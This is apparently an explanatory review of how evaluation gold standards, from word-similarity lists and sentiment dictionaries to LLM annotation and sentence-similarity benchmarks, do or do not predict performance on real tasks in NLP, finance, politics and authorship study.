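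The window size in word2vec is a maximum. For each word in the text, the program picks a random width between 1 and that maximum, so nearby words count for more than distant ones even at a setting of 30.

### Working out the correlation

The scores for WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and chunking show how the lists compare with a task.

| Window | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | Chunking | Rank by WordSim-353 | Rank by chunking | Squared difference |
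|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6211 | 0.3439 | 0.9143 | 9 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.6524 | 0.3300 | 0.9070 | 8 | 2 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.6658 | 0.3177 | 0.9058 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.6732 | 0.3144 | 0.9052 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.6839 | 0.3005 | 0.8982 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.6991 | 0.2909 | 0.8821 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.6994 | 0.2873 | 0.8761 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.7002 | 0.2811 | 0.8694 | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| 30 | 0.6981 | 0.2705 | 0.8604 | 4 | 9 | 25 |

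The squared rank differences add up to 228. With nine sets of vectors, n(n² − 1) is 720, so rho = 1 − 6 × 228/720 = −0.90. The WordSim-353 order is almost the reverse of the chunking order. The SimLex-999 scores fall steadily from window 1 to window 30, as the chunking scores do, so every rank difference is zero and rho is 1.00.

The other two tasks give similar results. WordSim-353 correlates at −0.88 with part-of-speech tagging and at −0.75 with finding names, while SimLex-999 correlates with them at 0.98 and 0.85 respectively.

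### What the wrong list would have cost

A developer who chose by WordSim-353 score would have taken a window of 25 and got a chunking score of 0.8694, compared with 0.9143 for a window of 1. Part-of-speech tagging accuracy would have been 95.60 per cent instead of 96.91, which means about 1,700 more wrong labels in a test text of some 130,000 words. The score for finding names would have dropped less, from 0.8522 to 0.8399.

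The same calculation is possible for every list.

| List | Rho with chunking | Window with the best list score | Chunking score at that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.9143 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.9058 |
| Rare Word | −0.42 | 5 | 0.9052 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.57 | 20 | 0.8761 |
| YP-130 | −0.82 | 30 | 0.8604 |
| MC-30 | −0.87 | 20 | 0.8761 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | 25 | 0.8694 |
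| MEN | −0.98 | 25 | 0.8694 |

The paper's text gives MTurk-287 as the second list with a positive correlation, but in its table that list is MTurk-771. The table also mistakenly repeats the MTurk-287 figures in the row for Rare Word, a list of 2,034 pairs with uncommon words. The −0.42 above follows from the scores themselves.

Six of the eight lists correlate negatively with all three tasks, and Chiu and colleagues conclude that a developer would do better to choose at random than to use any of the six. For chunking, a random choice among the nine sets averages 0.891, which beats choosing the top-scoring set on five of these lists. The exception is Rare Word, because its best-scoring window is 5, which is a good choice for chunking.

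### Does similarity explain it?

Chiu and colleagues suggest that SimLex-999 does well because it separates similarity from relatedness. On most of the other lists, vectors that mix up the two score no lower.

They checked this on the two parts of WordSim-353. From window 1 to window 25, the score on the relatedness part rose from 0.543 to 0.657, but on the similarity part only from 0.747 to 0.779. The larger rise for relatedness fits their explanation. But if similarity were all that mattered, the similarity part should have had higher scores with narrow windows, as SimLex-999 does. One possible reason it didn't is that, as Hill and colleagues objected, its ratings still come from people who were judging relatedness.

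### How far the result reaches

The nine sets of vectors differ only in window width, so a rho of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it appears. Any measure that falls steadily as the window widens would also correlate at 1.00 with chunking, even if it had nothing to do with meaning. For each list, the experiment mostly establishes whether scores rise or fall as the window widens. It doesn't establish that SimLex-999 scores would identify the better of two sets that differ in some other way.

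Grammatical function also matters in all three tasks, probably most in part-of-speech tagging and least in finding names, where the scores vary least. Because Chiu and colleagues kept the vectors fixed, the network couldn't improve a poor set during training. A developer who let the vectors change would probably have seen smaller differences in the scores.

The result doesn't make SimLex-999 the better list for a search engine either. The search company that commissioned the WordSim ratings wanted to know that *telescope* is related to *star*, and vectors with a window of 1 capture less of that kind of relation. Chiu and colleagues didn't test any search task, so their figures don't show which list would have predicted performance on one.

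### Other training methods and other tasks

A year earlier, *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compared six training methods instead of nine windows. All the vectors had 50 numbers per word and came from Wikipedia text of about the same date. The researchers used them for chunking and for deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, with a set of 50,000 reviews.

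| Training method | WordSim-353 (× 100) | Chunking | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (CBOW version) | 64.0 | 93.93 | 75.78 |
| GloVe | 54.8 | 93.93 | 74.87 |
| TSCCA | 54.4 | 94.09 | 75.02 |
| Collobert and Weston | 49.8 | 94.12 | 72.37 |
| Hellinger PCA | 32.9 | 93.96 | 69.45 |
| Random projection | 19.5 | 93.90 | 62.95 |
| No word vectors | – | 93.78 | 88.90 |

WordSim-353 ranks the word vectors in almost the same order as the film-review task. Only GloVe and TSCCA change places, so rho is 0.94. For chunking, rho is about 0.07. These correlations fit what Schnabel and colleagues had expected, that chunking would depend more on grammar and the reviews more on meaning. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) reports the same split for a different test, in which a program must pick the odd one out in a group of words.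 Scores on that test correlated above 0.97 with the film-review results of Schnabel's vectors, but poorly with the chunking results.

A developer would care more about the last row of the table than about either correlation. In that row, a program that counted the words in each review scored 88.90, far above any of the vectors. WordSim-353 ranked the six methods well for this task, but a ranking can't show whether any of them is worth using.

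The best and worst methods differ by only 0.22 points in chunking, whereas the best and worst windows in Chiu's experiment differed by 5.4. Schnabel's program had other information about the words and scored 93.78 without any vectors, while Chiu's had almost no information besides the vectors. How much a badly chosen set of vectors lowers the score therefore depends partly on what else the program uses.

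Schnabel's figures also make it harder to explain everything by the difference between similarity and relatedness. The similarity part of WordSim-353 ranks the six methods in the same order as the full list, so its ranking predicts chunking performance no better.

Schnabel and colleagues also checked WordSim-353 against people's direct preferences. For each of 100 words, they found words that each method placed close to it and asked online raters to pick the most similar one. The results largely agreed with those from the existing lists. WordSim-353 therefore seems to have been a fair measure of what people consider close in meaning, but that measure is of little help in predicting performance on chunking.

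Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018) ran a much larger comparison in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*. They point out that Chiu and colleagues had only nine data points. Rogers and colleagues used 60 sets of vectors, from three training methods, four ways of defining a word's context and five vector sizes. They tested these vectors on the same three kinds of labelling and on five other tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

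Rogers and colleagues found that the word-pair lists correlated only weakly with the three labelling tasks, but did correlate with the other five tasks. The labelling results agree with those of Chiu and colleagues for most lists, but SimLex-999 was an exception in the earlier study and not in this one. This is probably because Rogers and colleagues didn't vary the window width, which was always 2 when the context was ordinary neighbouring words. Scores on nearly all their lists also rose and fell together, so SimLex-999 had little chance to stand out.

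They then looked at which words end up close together in each set of vectors. Sets did better on the labelling tasks when a word's neighbours shared its part of speech, grammatical form, or prefixes and suffixes. This supports the idea that labelling depends on grammatical function, though function isn't enough by itself. GloVe scored higher than word2vec's skip-gram version for neighbours with the same part of speech (35.5 against 31.7), yet did much worse in chunking (66.1 against 78.2).

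Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, found a similar mismatch when they varied the number of values in each vector. Scores on the word lists generally rose up to about 300 values, but 50 were sometimes enough for practical tasks, and too many made the results worse in finding names. Of the windows they tried (1, 5 and 10), the widest did best on the relatedness part of WordSim-353. Vectors trained on grammatical relations did best both on SimLex-999 and in analysing the grammar of sentences.

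### How precise the lists are

Some of the differences developers acted on were very small. In Chiu's experiment, the WordSim-353 scores for windows 16 to 30 all lie between 0.698 and 0.700. In *A critique of word similarity as a method for evaluating distributional semantic models*, Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016) measured how much such scores depend on which word pairs are on the list. They drew 500 random samples from each list, each as long as the list, with some pairs repeated and others missing. They then scored one set of word2vec vectors on every sample.

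| List | Number of pairs | Mean rho | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Even random vectors sometimes scored as high as 0.55 on the 30 word pairs of MC-30. This figure overstates the uncertainty in comparing two sets of vectors, because a difficult word pair tends to lower both scores. But a lead of 0.001 on WordSim-353 is no reason to prefer a window size of 25 to one of 20.

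Batchkarov and colleagues also proposed a check for new lists. The builder adds increasing random noise to a set of vectors, and the vectors' score on a good list should keep falling. MC-30 and RG-65 failed this check. Le (2017), in *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets*, repeated the procedure with artificial data and found that lists of that size sometimes passed and sometimes failed, even with 500 repetitions. Le argues that the check reveals only the size of a list. That seems right, but it does not affect the sampling results above.

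### Whether to keep using the lists

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, are the most critical of the lists. They collected seven problems from earlier work and ran no new experiment. One problem is that scores on the lists are only weakly linked to performance on practical tasks. Another is that a label such as "similar" means different things in different tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, *cat* and *man* are alike because both are nouns, but vectors made for tagging lose marks on a word list for treating them as alike. Faruqui and colleagues recommend comparing vectors on the task itself until someone finds a better method.

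They go too far when they cite Schnabel and colleagues among the evidence that word lists don't correlate strongly with tasks such as sentiment analysis. In Schnabel's own tables, the methods rank in almost the same order on WordSim-353 as they do on film reviews. Rogers and colleagues later also found a positive correlation for sentiment.

Batchkarov and colleagues agree that each application has its own kind of similarity. In their example, "good acting" and "cluttered set" express opposite opinions of a play, but a program that collects theatre news should treat them as similar. They would still use the word lists as a quick, rough check early in development. That seems reasonable for tasks like the five on which Rogers and colleagues found a correlation. For a tagger, the check could easily favour the worse vectors. Chiu and colleagues released their test programs so that others could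 run the tasks directly.

Later papers drew opposite conclusions from the 2016 experiment. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) cites Chiu and Faruqui for the claim that tests such as word similarity "have no correlation with downstream performance". But Chiu and colleagues found strong correlations, most of them negative. *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) reports that its new method beat the others on SimLex-999, with a score of 0.462, and then cites the experiment for that list's high correlation with chunking and finding names. But the new method differed from its rivals in how it learned the vectors, a factor Chiu and colleagues hadn't varied.

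## Text analysis in literature, politics and finance

Scholars also use programs built with word vectors and word lists to study large collections of text. A historian may trace how a political idea spread through a century of newspapers, and an economist may study whether gloomy annual reports coincide with falling share prices. Most scholars take a ready-made tool and never see the gold standards its developers used.

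Karlgren (2021) argues in *How Lexical Gold Standards Have Effects On The Usefulness Of Text Analysis* that every gold standard assumes a use case, even a plain list of words. The usual lists suit tools that identify what a text is about, so developers who choose and adjust components by their scores on these lists will tend to build tools that favour topic, even if they intend the tools to be general. But many questions in the humanities and social sciences have little to do with topic. Karlgren's examples include who wrote a work, how schools of thought influenced each other, and how people's well-being shows in their writing.

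### Nouns and topics

The argument starts from the premise that people mostly use noun phrases to pick out what they are talking about and verb phrases to say something about it. A text with the words *helicopter*, *rotor* and *airfield* is easy to tell from one with *cow*, *milk* and *dairy*, but *see*, *move* and *yield* could appear in either. Topic words also come in bursts. *Rotor* is missing from most texts but appears several times in one about helicopters.

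Karlgren counted words in two years of news, about 170,000 documents with more than 72 million words.

| | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 24 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| Different words | 200,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| In more than 100 documents | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| In more than 1,000 documents | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| More than twice in the same document, in over 100 documents | 2% | 3% | 6% |

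The average verb occurs 875 times in this collection, and the average noun 120 times. The last row gives a rough idea of how often words occur in bursts. About a third of the nouns found in more than 100 documents occur three or more times in each of more than 100 documents, compared with about a fifth of the verbs.

Most of the standard word lists consist mainly of nouns. Nouns make up all of RG-65, 97 per cent of WordSim-353 and 67 per cent of SimLex-999, but only 21 per cent of the TOEFL questions and 25 per cent of a set of 8,000 grammatical analogies.

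The evidence that these lists distort the judgement of tools is weaker. Karlgren reports no experiment in which a tool chosen with a noun-heavy list did worse on a question about style or opinion. The window experiment by Chiu and colleagues comes closest, since wide windows, which pick up more of the topic, scored better on most of the lists. But narrow windows scored better on SimLex-999, which also consists mainly of nouns, so the share of nouns can't be the whole explanation.

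### How term weighting favours topic

The preference for topic is easier to see in term weighting, a step in which a program decides how much each word should count. Karen Sparck Jones proposed in 1972 that a match on a rare, specific word should count for more than a match on a common one. A simple version gives each word the weight

ln(N / number of documents that contain the word)

where N is the number of documents in the collection and ln is the natural logarithm. In a collection of 170,000 documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them gets ln(1,700) = 7.44. A word that occurs in 100,000 of them gets ln(1.7) = 0.53, so it would have to appear 14 times in a text to count as much as one appearance of the rare word. A word that occurs in every document gets ln(1) = 0 and drops out altogether.

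This works well for a search engine, because a word that appears on every page can't help pick out the few relevant ones. Many programs go further and start by deleting the most common words, such as *the*, *by* and *on*, which programmers call stop words. According to Karlgren, almost every beginners' guide to text analysis recommends removing them, and most guides mention removing punctuation too. Researchers usually take both steps before running a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. Historians and literary scholars often use topic models, and Karlgren warns that this preparation may delete the features that would have answered their question.

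### Who wrote the Federalist Papers

A famous study of who wrote the Federalist Papers shows what a scholar could lose. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Of the 77 essays that appeared in newspapers, 12 were in dispute between Hamilton and Madison. The two men wrote in much the same style. In the undisputed essays, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

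Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, looked for words that Hamilton and Madison each used at a steady rate whatever the subject. The best was *upon*, which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand. They distrusted words like *war*, because an essay on the armed forces will contain the word often and an essay on voting hardly at all, whoever the author is.

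Their counts for 98 papers of known authorship, some from outside the Federalist, show that term weighting would have discarded a useful clue to the author and kept a misleading one. Madison and Hamilton both used *by* in every paper, but Madison used it at least 11 times per thousand words in 30 of his 50 papers, and Hamilton in only 5 of his 48. Because *by* occurs in all 98 papers, its weight is ln(98/98) = 0, and the program would ignore it. The misleading clue, *war*, occurs in 60 papers, so its weight is ln(98/60) = 0.49.

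Mosteller and Wallace also tested how well different kinds of words told the two authors apart. They used about half of the 98 papers to choose and weight 20 words, then scored the other half. The table gives the distance between the two authors' average scores, in standard deviations.

| Words | Papers used for choosing | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| *upon* | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| *as, at, by, of, on, there* | 3.5 | 2.5 |
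| *although, while, whilst* and four similar words | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| *would* | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| *innovation, language, vigor, voice* | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| *destruction* | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| All 20 | 6.9 | 4.5 |

On the other papers, the words with more meaning lost most of their power to separate the authors, while *upon* lost none. All 20 words together still separated every Hamilton paper from every Madison paper.

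For their main study they used Bayes' theorem, a rule for adjusting odds based on evidence. In their illustration, Hamilton uses *also* 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. The chance of finding it four times in a 2,000-word paper is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did, which shifts the odds about tenfold towards Madison. The shifts from several independent words are multiplied together. In the main study they attributed all 12 disputed papers to Madison. The simpler method with 20 words pointed to Madison for most of them but was inconclusive for No. 55.

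A scholar who followed the beginners' guides would have deleted *by*, *on*, *there* and probably *upon* before starting. Most of the remaining words would be like those in the table's *innovation* and *destruction* rows, so a program using them would probably group the essays by subject. Gill and Swartz (2011) explain that later authorship studies kept using function words, the small words that join the others together, because they reflect an author's unconscious preferences on any topic.

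The example supports Karlgren's point about preparation and weighting, but it doesn't show that a noun-heavy gold standard caused anyone to choose the wrong tool. The best-studied cases of ready-made tools in use come from finance and politics.

### Negative words in company reports

Finance researchers often measure a document's tone by counting its negative words. For years, many took those words from the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which came from psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied the dictionary's negative list to 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008, totaling about 2.5 billion words.

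Almost three-quarters (73.8 per cent) of the negative words counted aren't usually negative in a financial report. Every occurrence is included, so a few very common words have a large effect on this share. *Tax*, *costs*, *capital*, *cost*, *expense* and *expenses* account for more than a fifth of the count. *Vice* is also listed as negative, but in a company report it is usually part of the title "vice-president".

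Some of the errors also depend on the industry. *Mine* is the most common "negative" word in reports from coal companies, and it made up over a quarter of the negative word count in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. *Cancer* is among the ten most common for drug companies. A researcher who found that negative reports were associated with low returns might have found only that mining shares had a bad year.

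The 73.8 per cent figure depends on Loughran and McDonald's own judgement of what is negative in finance. They read through the words in at least 5 per cent of the reports and drew up a new list of 2,337 words, about half of which were also on the Harvard list. The additions include *restated*, *litigation* and *felony*.

As a check that didn't rely on their own judgement, they compared both lists with share prices. They measured each company's return over the four days from the filing of its report, minus the market's return, and allowed for company size, industry and several other factors. Reports with a higher share of negative words from the finance list were followed by lower returns (t = −2.64), but there was no clear link for the Harvard list (t = −1.35). A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is conventionally considered significant.

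Then they added term weighting, and the difference nearly disappeared, with the Harvard list reaching −3.16 and the finance list −3.11. Words like *tax* and *costs* appear in nearly every report, so the weighting gives them almost no influence. The same formula would spoil an authorship study, but it helps here because the researcher wants to know what sets one report apart from the rest.

The choice of list still mattered for some questions. Even with term weighting, only the finance list was significantly linked to lawsuits over alleged accounting fraud (z = 2.85, against 1.56 for the Harvard list). The results on returns are rather fragile. When Loughran and McDonald shortened the period from four days to three, neither list was significant without weighting. In all versions, the words and the other factors together explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in returns.

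CFA Institute's *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015) summarises similar criticism of Diction, another general-purpose program, whose optimistic and pessimistic words include *vice*, *gross* and *none*. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance*, Loughran and McDonald (2021) note that researchers have also used the finance list and other word lists on tweets, which none of the lists were designed for.

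### Positive words and political support

Political scientists often want to know a writer's stance, meaning whether the writer is for or against something. Many have measured it with sentiment tools, which classify the tone of a text as positive or negative. Stance and sentiment nearly always agree in a film review, but in politics a person can support a protest by writing angrily about the government.

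VADER, a popular sentiment tool, has a vocabulary of over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoji. Ten online workers scored each entry from −4 to 4, and a set of rules adjusts the scores for features such as capital letters and the word *not*. Its name refers to emotional tone, but its makers also described it as a tool for finding opinions, so a user could easily mistake it for a measure of stance.

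Bestvater and Monroe (2023) tested this use in *Sentiment Is Not Stance*. An earlier study had run VADER on 2.5 million tweets about the Women's March of January 2017, a protest against the incoming Republican administration, and taken their positive tone as a sign of broad support. Bestvater and Monroe collected about 20,000 other tweets about the march and labelled each by hand for tone and for stance.

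| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| For the march | 13,242 | 3,723 |
| Against the march | 494 | 2,153 |

Of the tweets with a negative tone, 63 per cent supported the march. A tool that judged tone perfectly would label 70 per cent of all the tweets positive, whereas 87 per cent supported the march. The earlier study was therefore right that support was strong, but its method would understate it.

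The errors also weaken comparisons between groups of people. Bestvater and Monroe estimated the politics of 1,500 authors from the accounts they followed, on a scale from −2.5 (very liberal) to 2.5 (very conservative). Each step towards the conservative end lowered the odds of supporting the march by about 85 per cent according to the hand labels, but by only 30 per cent according to VADER. Bestvater and Monroe also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on hand-labelled stance, and it gave a figure of 53 per cent.

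A better sentiment tool doesn't solve the problem. Bestvater and Monroe took 7,146 answers that mentioned Donald Trump from a survey that asked Americans what in politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. They inferred each answer's tone from the question and its stance from the respondent's other answers. The table shows the F-scores, including those of Lexicoder, a sentiment word list made for political texts.

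| Tool | Tone | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicoder | 0.668 | 0.633 |
| VADER | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| BERT, trained on tone | 0.875 | 0.724 |
| BERT, trained on stance | – | 0.854 |

Replacing VADER with BERT raised the tone score by 0.21 but the stance score by only 0.10. Training BERT on the right labels added another 0.13.

The most extreme case was a set of tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court in 2018. Both sides were angry, and tone and stance were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). BERT trained on tone had an F-score of 0.954 for tone, but none of the sentiment tools did much better than guessing for stance. A researcher who relied on the tone-trained BERT would have concluded that liberals and conservatives disliked Kavanaugh about equally. BERT trained on stance had an F-score of 0.938 for stance and showed the same strong divide between the two groups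 as the hand labels.

### Language models as annotators

Researchers can now skip the word lists and ask a large language model to label each text for whatever they want to measure, such as stance. This removes the most obvious mismatch, and many studies report that models label texts as well as people do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice and found that 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions. Of those 85, 48 didn't discuss checking the model's labels.

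Studies that check their labels usually report accuracy or an F-score, which treats every wrong label alike. But social scientists rarely need the label of any one text. They use the labels to compare groups, such as how often two parties take right-wing positions on the economy, and for such comparisons it matters a great deal which labels are wrong.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and 30 per cent of each set are right-wing. A model labels all of the first party's sentences correctly but wrongly marks 140 of the second party's as right-wing, perhaps because that party uses more business vocabulary. The model is 93 per cent accurate overall, but by its labels 30 per cent of the first party's sentences are right-wing and 44 per cent of the second's, a large and statistically significant difference that doesn't exist. If the same 140 errors had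 been spread evenly over both parties, the researcher would have found no difference.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks with human labels from published social science, and had 18 language models label the same texts using several versions of the instructions. They tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. Each hypothesis was about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as tweets with and without the word "Trump".

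A model's labels could lead to a wrong conclusion in three ways. They could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference that the human labels showed, or reverse its direction. For GPT-4o, the best of the models, the rates of these errors were 26, 32 and 4 per cent. The overall risk was about 31 per cent, the average of the error rate where there was no real difference (26 per cent) and the rate where there was one (32 + 4 = 36 per cent). The smallest models had a risk of 50 per cent, hardly better than the 53 per cent for labels assigned at random.

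Models with better F-scores generally had a lower risk of leading to wrong conclusions, but the risk could be high even when the score was good. On an essay-labelling task, some labels with an F-score of 93 per cent led to wrong conclusions half the time. On another task, an F-score of 96 per cent came with a risk of 16 per cent. The risk also varied widely between tasks, from about 5 per cent for recognising humour to over 65 per cent for some models on political ideology. How well the human raters agreed on a task didn't predict the risk.

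These figures probably make the model's labels look somewhat worse than they are. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count an error, although the two results are nearly the same. The risk of error was highest for results close to the 0.05 threshold, at around 70 per cent, but it was still considerable for results far from it.

GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Among the models tested, the larger ones had a lower risk, although the gains shrank with size, so 31 per cent is unlikely to be right for a current model. A more accurate model can still give misleading results if most of its remaining errors fall on one side of the comparison, and overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall.

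### When a tool transfers, and what it costs to check

A tool can still be useful outside the job its makers had in mind. Karlgren concedes that when people use tools for a slightly different purpose, "everything may work out perfectly fine". The Harvard list did as well as the finance list on share returns once the researchers weighted the words. VADER got the direction of opinion on the Women's March right, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether supporters outnumbered opponents. *Stay Tuned* (2025), a study of language models for detecting stance, found that training a model on opinions about one target can sometimes replace training it on the target of interest.

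Researchers can't tell from a tool's published score which of these cases they are in. The Women's March and Kavanaugh tweets were both short political messages from the same website, yet the same kind of tool was passable on one set and useless on the other. Karlgren wants users to find out what a tool was built for and to take responsibility for those assumptions when they draw conclusions. Better documentation, discussed later, would make that easier. In the meantime, researchers can label a sample of their own texts by hand and compare the labels with the tool's output.

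A small sample is enough to reveal a large mismatch. If a tool labels 80 of 100 randomly chosen texts correctly, its true accuracy is probably within about 8 percentage points of 80 per cent. A sample of that size would have shown that sentiment tools were close to guessing on texts about Kavanaugh. One person can label 100 texts in 50 minutes, at half a minute each.

Checking for lopsided errors takes more work. With 50 texts from each of two groups, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the 14-point gap in the manifesto example could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires roughly 500 texts from each group. Labelling them takes one person more than eight hours, and the work doubles if a second person labels everything to check consistency. Difficult texts take longer, and some need an expert.

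*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) offers researchers an easier way to start. They can look up on a website whether any model suits their task, run the benchmarks themselves, or ask to have them run. This can narrow the choice of model, but the researcher's own texts may still differ from those in the benchmark.

Hand labels can also be used to train or choose a model. Bestvater and Monroe recommend training a new classifier on them to measure exactly the quantity the researcher is interested in. They call the necessary training set small, though their own for the Women's March had about 20,000 tweets. Baumann and colleagues used their hand labels to pick the best model for each hypothesis, which lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

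They also tried statistical methods that use a few human labels to correct for a model's errors. With 100 human labels, one method brought false discoveries down to the usual 5 per cent, but the methods also missed many more real differences, raising the share missed by up to 60 percentage points.

Leaving the language model out gave the best results on average. Testing the hypotheses on 1,000 human labels alone had an overall risk of about 20 per cent, lower than any method that included the model's labels. With only 100 human labels and no model, false discoveries were around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers simply added the model's labels to the human ones. Researchers who can get only very few human labels may still do better with a strong model's help, particularly if missing a real difference would be the worse mistake.

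## Sentence similarity scores and the choice of a search tool

Search engines, plagiarism checkers and translation software have to compare whole sentences or longer texts, so a list of word pairs is not much help in choosing among them. Since 2012 their developers have had a gold standard of sentence pairs, called Semantic Textual Similarity. Its creators expected a tool that scored well on it to be useful in many applications. This has proved roughly true for some applications and false for others.

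### Rating sentence pairs from 0 to 5

Semantic Textual Similarity began as a contest at SemEval, a series of workshops where teams test their software on the same data. One organiser, Agirre, had helped to split WordSim-353 in 2009. Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) explain in *SemEval-2012 Task 6* that they took sentence pairs from existing collections because two sentences picked at random are nearly always unrelated. The collections included news reports of the same event, descriptions of short videos, and machine translations alongside human translations of the same text. Five online workers rated each pair, and 35 teams submitted 88 entries.

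In *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), raters score how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the sentences have the same meaning, and a 0 that they have nothing in common. A 1 means that they share only a topic, and a 2 that they share some details. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is whether the information that differs is important. "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" are given as an example of a 4, so the couch is treated as unimportant. The couch would be important to someone searching a photo library for couches. The scale doesn't specify a use, so raters have to decide for themselves what is important.

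The organisers scored each entry by the Pearson correlation between its scores and the average ratings, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line. Unlike Spearman's rho, which uses only the order of the scores, Pearson correlation uses their values. Both measures include every pair on the list, whether or not its sentences are similar. The best entries in 2012 scored above 0.80, while a simple count of shared words scored 0.31.

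The contest ran every year until 2017, when Cer and colleagues published a selection of the English pairs as the STS Benchmark. They listed translation, summarisation, question answering and search among the applications. Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) report in *Just Rank* that many developers of search and clustering tools used sentence similarity as their main or only test.

### Which part of the scale matters

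Reimers, Beyer and Gurevych (2016), in *Task-Oriented Intrinsic Evaluation of Semantic Textual Similarity*, argue that many applications depend on only part of the similarity scale. A plagiarism checker flags documents that score above a threshold, so it only matters which side of the threshold a document falls on. A search engine has to put the few best matches at the top, and the order of the thousands below them hardly matters. A program that summarizes a long text by extracting sentences needs sentences that differ, so that the summary doesn't repeat itself.

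In this invented example, three tools score the same six sentence pairs.

| Human rating | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Correlation** | **0.77** | **0.77** | **0.43** |

With tool A and a threshold of 3.5, a plagiarism checker would miss the pair with identical meaning and flag the pair rated 3. A search engine using A would rank the pair rated 3 first. Tools B and C make neither mistake, although C has by far the lowest correlation. A is the best of the three for a summary because it gives its lowest score to the pair with nothing in common, while B gives its lowest to the pair rated 2 and C to the pair rated 3.

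Search engineers often judge a tool's top results with a measure called nDCG. It adds up the human ratings of those results, giving less weight to those further down, and divides by the highest total possible. In the version that Reimers and colleagues used, the first two results get full weight, so for the top two, A scores (3 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 0.78, and B and C score 1.

Reimers and colleagues re-ranked the 88 entries from 2012 using other measures. Replacing Pearson correlation with Spearman's rho moved entries by 6.6 places on average, and one entry by 21. Using nDCG on the whole list moved them by 19.0 places on average. Using nDCG on only the top 3, 5 and 10 pairs moved them by an average of 29.4 places, about as much as a random shuffle would (29.3). Some of that movement is probably noise, since so few pairs decide the result.

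### Fourteen systems in three applications

A different ranking isn't necessarily a better one, so Reimers and colleagues also tried 14 similarity systems in three applications. In the first, a system had to sort 95 short answers about computer science by how much their writers had copied from Wikipedia. The other two used articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose journalists had linked related articles. The second task was to decide whether two articles were related, and the third was to find a related article in a larger set. The choice of system made a large difference, especially in the third task, where the best system was right 67 per cent of the time and the worst 6 per cent.

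The researchers then ranked the systems on the 2012 sentence pairs by 16 measures and compared each ranking with the results in the applications. The table gives the rho for some of these measures.

| Measure on the sentence pairs | Copying from Wikipedia | Related or not | Finding a related article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Spearman's rho | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
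| nDCG, top pairs only | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| F-score, pairs below 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| F-score, pairs above 3.5 | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Both F-scores combined | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The official measure was useless for choosing a system. Its correlation with performance was negative in two of the three applications. But with only 14 systems, chance can easily produce a rho between about −0.54 and 0.54, so the negative figures are better read as a sign of no relationship than of a reversed one.

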